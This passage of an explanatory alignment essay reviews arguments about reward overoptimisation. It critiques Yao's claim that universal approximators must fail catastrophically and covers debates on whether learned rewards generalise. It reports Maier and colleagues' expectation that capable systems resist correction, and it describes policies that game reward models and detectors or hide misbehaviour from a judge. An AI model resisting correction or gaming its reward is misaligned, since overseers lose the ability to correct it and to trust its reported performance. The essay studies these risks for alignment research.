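They acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions and that nobody can measure the tails of a goal that nobody can write down. But not knowing which case applies isn't evidence for the worst one. Harder selection can also keep improving the goal as its correlation with the proxy tends to zero, contrary to the claim that optimisation then becomes useless. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both have a standard normal distribution, the correlation among the top 1% of models by proxy score is 0.30 and the goal averages 1.9. Among the top one in a million, the correlation falls to 0.19, but the goal averages 3.5.

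Maier and colleagues want a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, but that also makes it hard to say where the limit should be. Developers could impose a limit by stopping early or restricting a model's capacity. If early failures are recoverable, they could instead grade the policy's behaviour during training and stop when the true reward falls. Maier and colleagues expect capable systems to resist correction, since staying functional and hard to modify helps with almost any goal. The case for setting a limit in advance depends heavily on that expectation, and they note that other authors dispute it.

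### Does universality make catastrophe inevitable?

Yao (2025) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that every useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically at a dense set of inputs, meaning that tiny changes to those inputs cause dramatic changes in behaviour. Yao reasons that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, that universal approximators can approximate all these functions, and that real tasks require them to.

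Yao attributes the first step to Whitney's theorem but cites no work by Whitney. In 1955 Hassler Whitney studied the singularities of smooth maps from the plane to the plane, the points where a map's derivative is not invertible. He showed that the only singularities of typical maps are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points. Curves and isolated points have no area, so the singularities of a typical map are sparse.

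For a function with a single output, such as a reward, a singularity in Whitney's sense is a point where the slope is zero in every direction. The slope of a smooth function varies continuously, so if these points were dense, the slope would be zero everywhere and the function would be constant. Such a reward would be completely stable, because changing the input would never change its value.

"Typical" in Whitney's theorem describes an open and dense set of maps. Such a set can have low probability, so Yao is also wrong to assume that "typical" means "with probability 1". For example, we can surround every fraction between 0 and 1 with a small open interval and keep the total length of the intervals below 0.01. Their union is open and dense, but a random number between 0 and 1 falls into it less than 1% of the time. Training also doesn't pick a network at random from all those of a given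 size.

The second step would fail even with a correct theorem about unstable functions. A universal class contains networks close to every continuous function, including every stable one, so the argument that networks are unsafe because some are close to unstable functions would equally show that networks are safe.

For ReLU networks, Yao treats the boundaries where units switch on or off as catastrophes, and calculates that with 100 units and two inputs, more than 40% of the input space is unstable. But a ReLU network is continuous, so only its slope changes at a boundary. In the length example, the hundred-piece network has about ten times as many bends as the ten-piece one, but each bend changes the slope by 0.02 instead of 0.2. Changing the length by a hundredth of a page never changes the hundred-piece network's score by more than 0.04.

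The formula for large networks has another error. Its lower bound on the share of unsafe inputs is $1-\exp(-\alpha C/\delta^{d-1})$, where $C$ is the network's complexity, $d$ the number of inputs, $\alpha$ a positive constant and $\delta$ the size of the input change. As $\delta$ shrinks, this bound rises towards 1, although a smaller change should be less likely to cross a boundary. With two inputs and $\delta=0.001$, Yao concludes that a safe network has a complexity of at most 0.000028, measured in units or parameters. That would rule out even a one-parameter network that outputs the same number for every input.

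The third step relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed imperceptibly so that a trained network gives a wrong answer. Yao takes them as proof that the tasks themselves are unstable, but they suggest the opposite, because the new answer is wrong only if the right answer hasn't changed. In some tasks the right answer does change abruptly, as when adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, but a network that changes its answer there is correct. Yao also points to the Fisher information matrix, but it describes how a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and users change only the inputs.

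Yao accepts that networks are useful in practice, and explains that ordinary data lie in a small part of the input space where failures are unlikely, while unusual inputs can easily trigger them. This repeats the earlier argument for concern without supplying its missing premise.

### Why a learned reward might generalise anyway

Some optimists argue that learned values should generalise further than capabilities, because judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. Human writing is full of value judgements, so a language model learns a lot about values before anyone trains it on preferences, and a reward model may need only a small extra layer. A reward model can also give low scores to outcomes for which its predictions are uncertain. The success of small verifiers paired with large generators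 on school mathematics offers some support for the argument.

*A central AI alignment problem* claims the opposite, that capabilities generalise better than alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* offers an explanation. Training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned with human values". On this view, the main obstacle isn't that the system is confused about what its supervisors want. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different things, since a system could judge outcomes very well and still not act on those judgements.

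Judging plans is also harder when a policy optimises against the judge. A search for a good plan needs to find only one, but the judge must avoid overrating any bad plan the policy can reach. Accuracy on typical plans is evidence of a low average error, but the judge could still overrate some bad plans. Every step of a proof is available to check, whereas a reward model may receive only the information a system shows it, and the system can misbehave in ways that information doesn't reveal. Treating uncertain outcomes as bad works only if the reward model can identify which outcomes it is uncertain about.

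Another hope is that pretraining narrows the candidate concepts. A language model already groups situations roughly as people do, so the data need only pick out the right concept. The questioner in the 2023 dialogue compares this to a million rounds of twenty questions. He suggests that with a trillion varied examples, any remaining ambiguity in the concept might not matter. He could accept a system deciding that simulated people count as people, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with things that act happy and feel nothing.

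Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one candidate in a million, but only if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Examples of happy people don't distinguish feeling happy from looking happy unless some show one without the other and are labeled correctly. The other participant thinks things might turn out well if a system really aimed at the human concept of happiness, but considers getting it to do so the hard part.

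Developers can also keep the policy near its data, with a KL penalty or a detector that flags unfamiliar outcomes. Flagging an unfamiliar outcome is easier than scoring it. But a policy that searches for high scores will also search for strange outcomes that the detector misses. Penalising everything unfamiliar might also make a system try to prevent good changes in the world. Restricting the system to plans that people have already approved would make it safer but much less useful.

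One commenter on *The Extrapolation Problem* proposed a middle course, in which a system extends its data a little at a time, uses its existing judgement to check each new example, and applies little optimisation pressure. In the length example, the result depends on who checks the new examples. Suppose a policy lengthens its answers by a tenth of a page at a time, starting from one page. If people score each new length, their eleventh score, at 2.1 pages, shows that the reward has started to fall. If the policy relies on the ten-piece network's scores instead, those scores rise steadily all the way to six pages.
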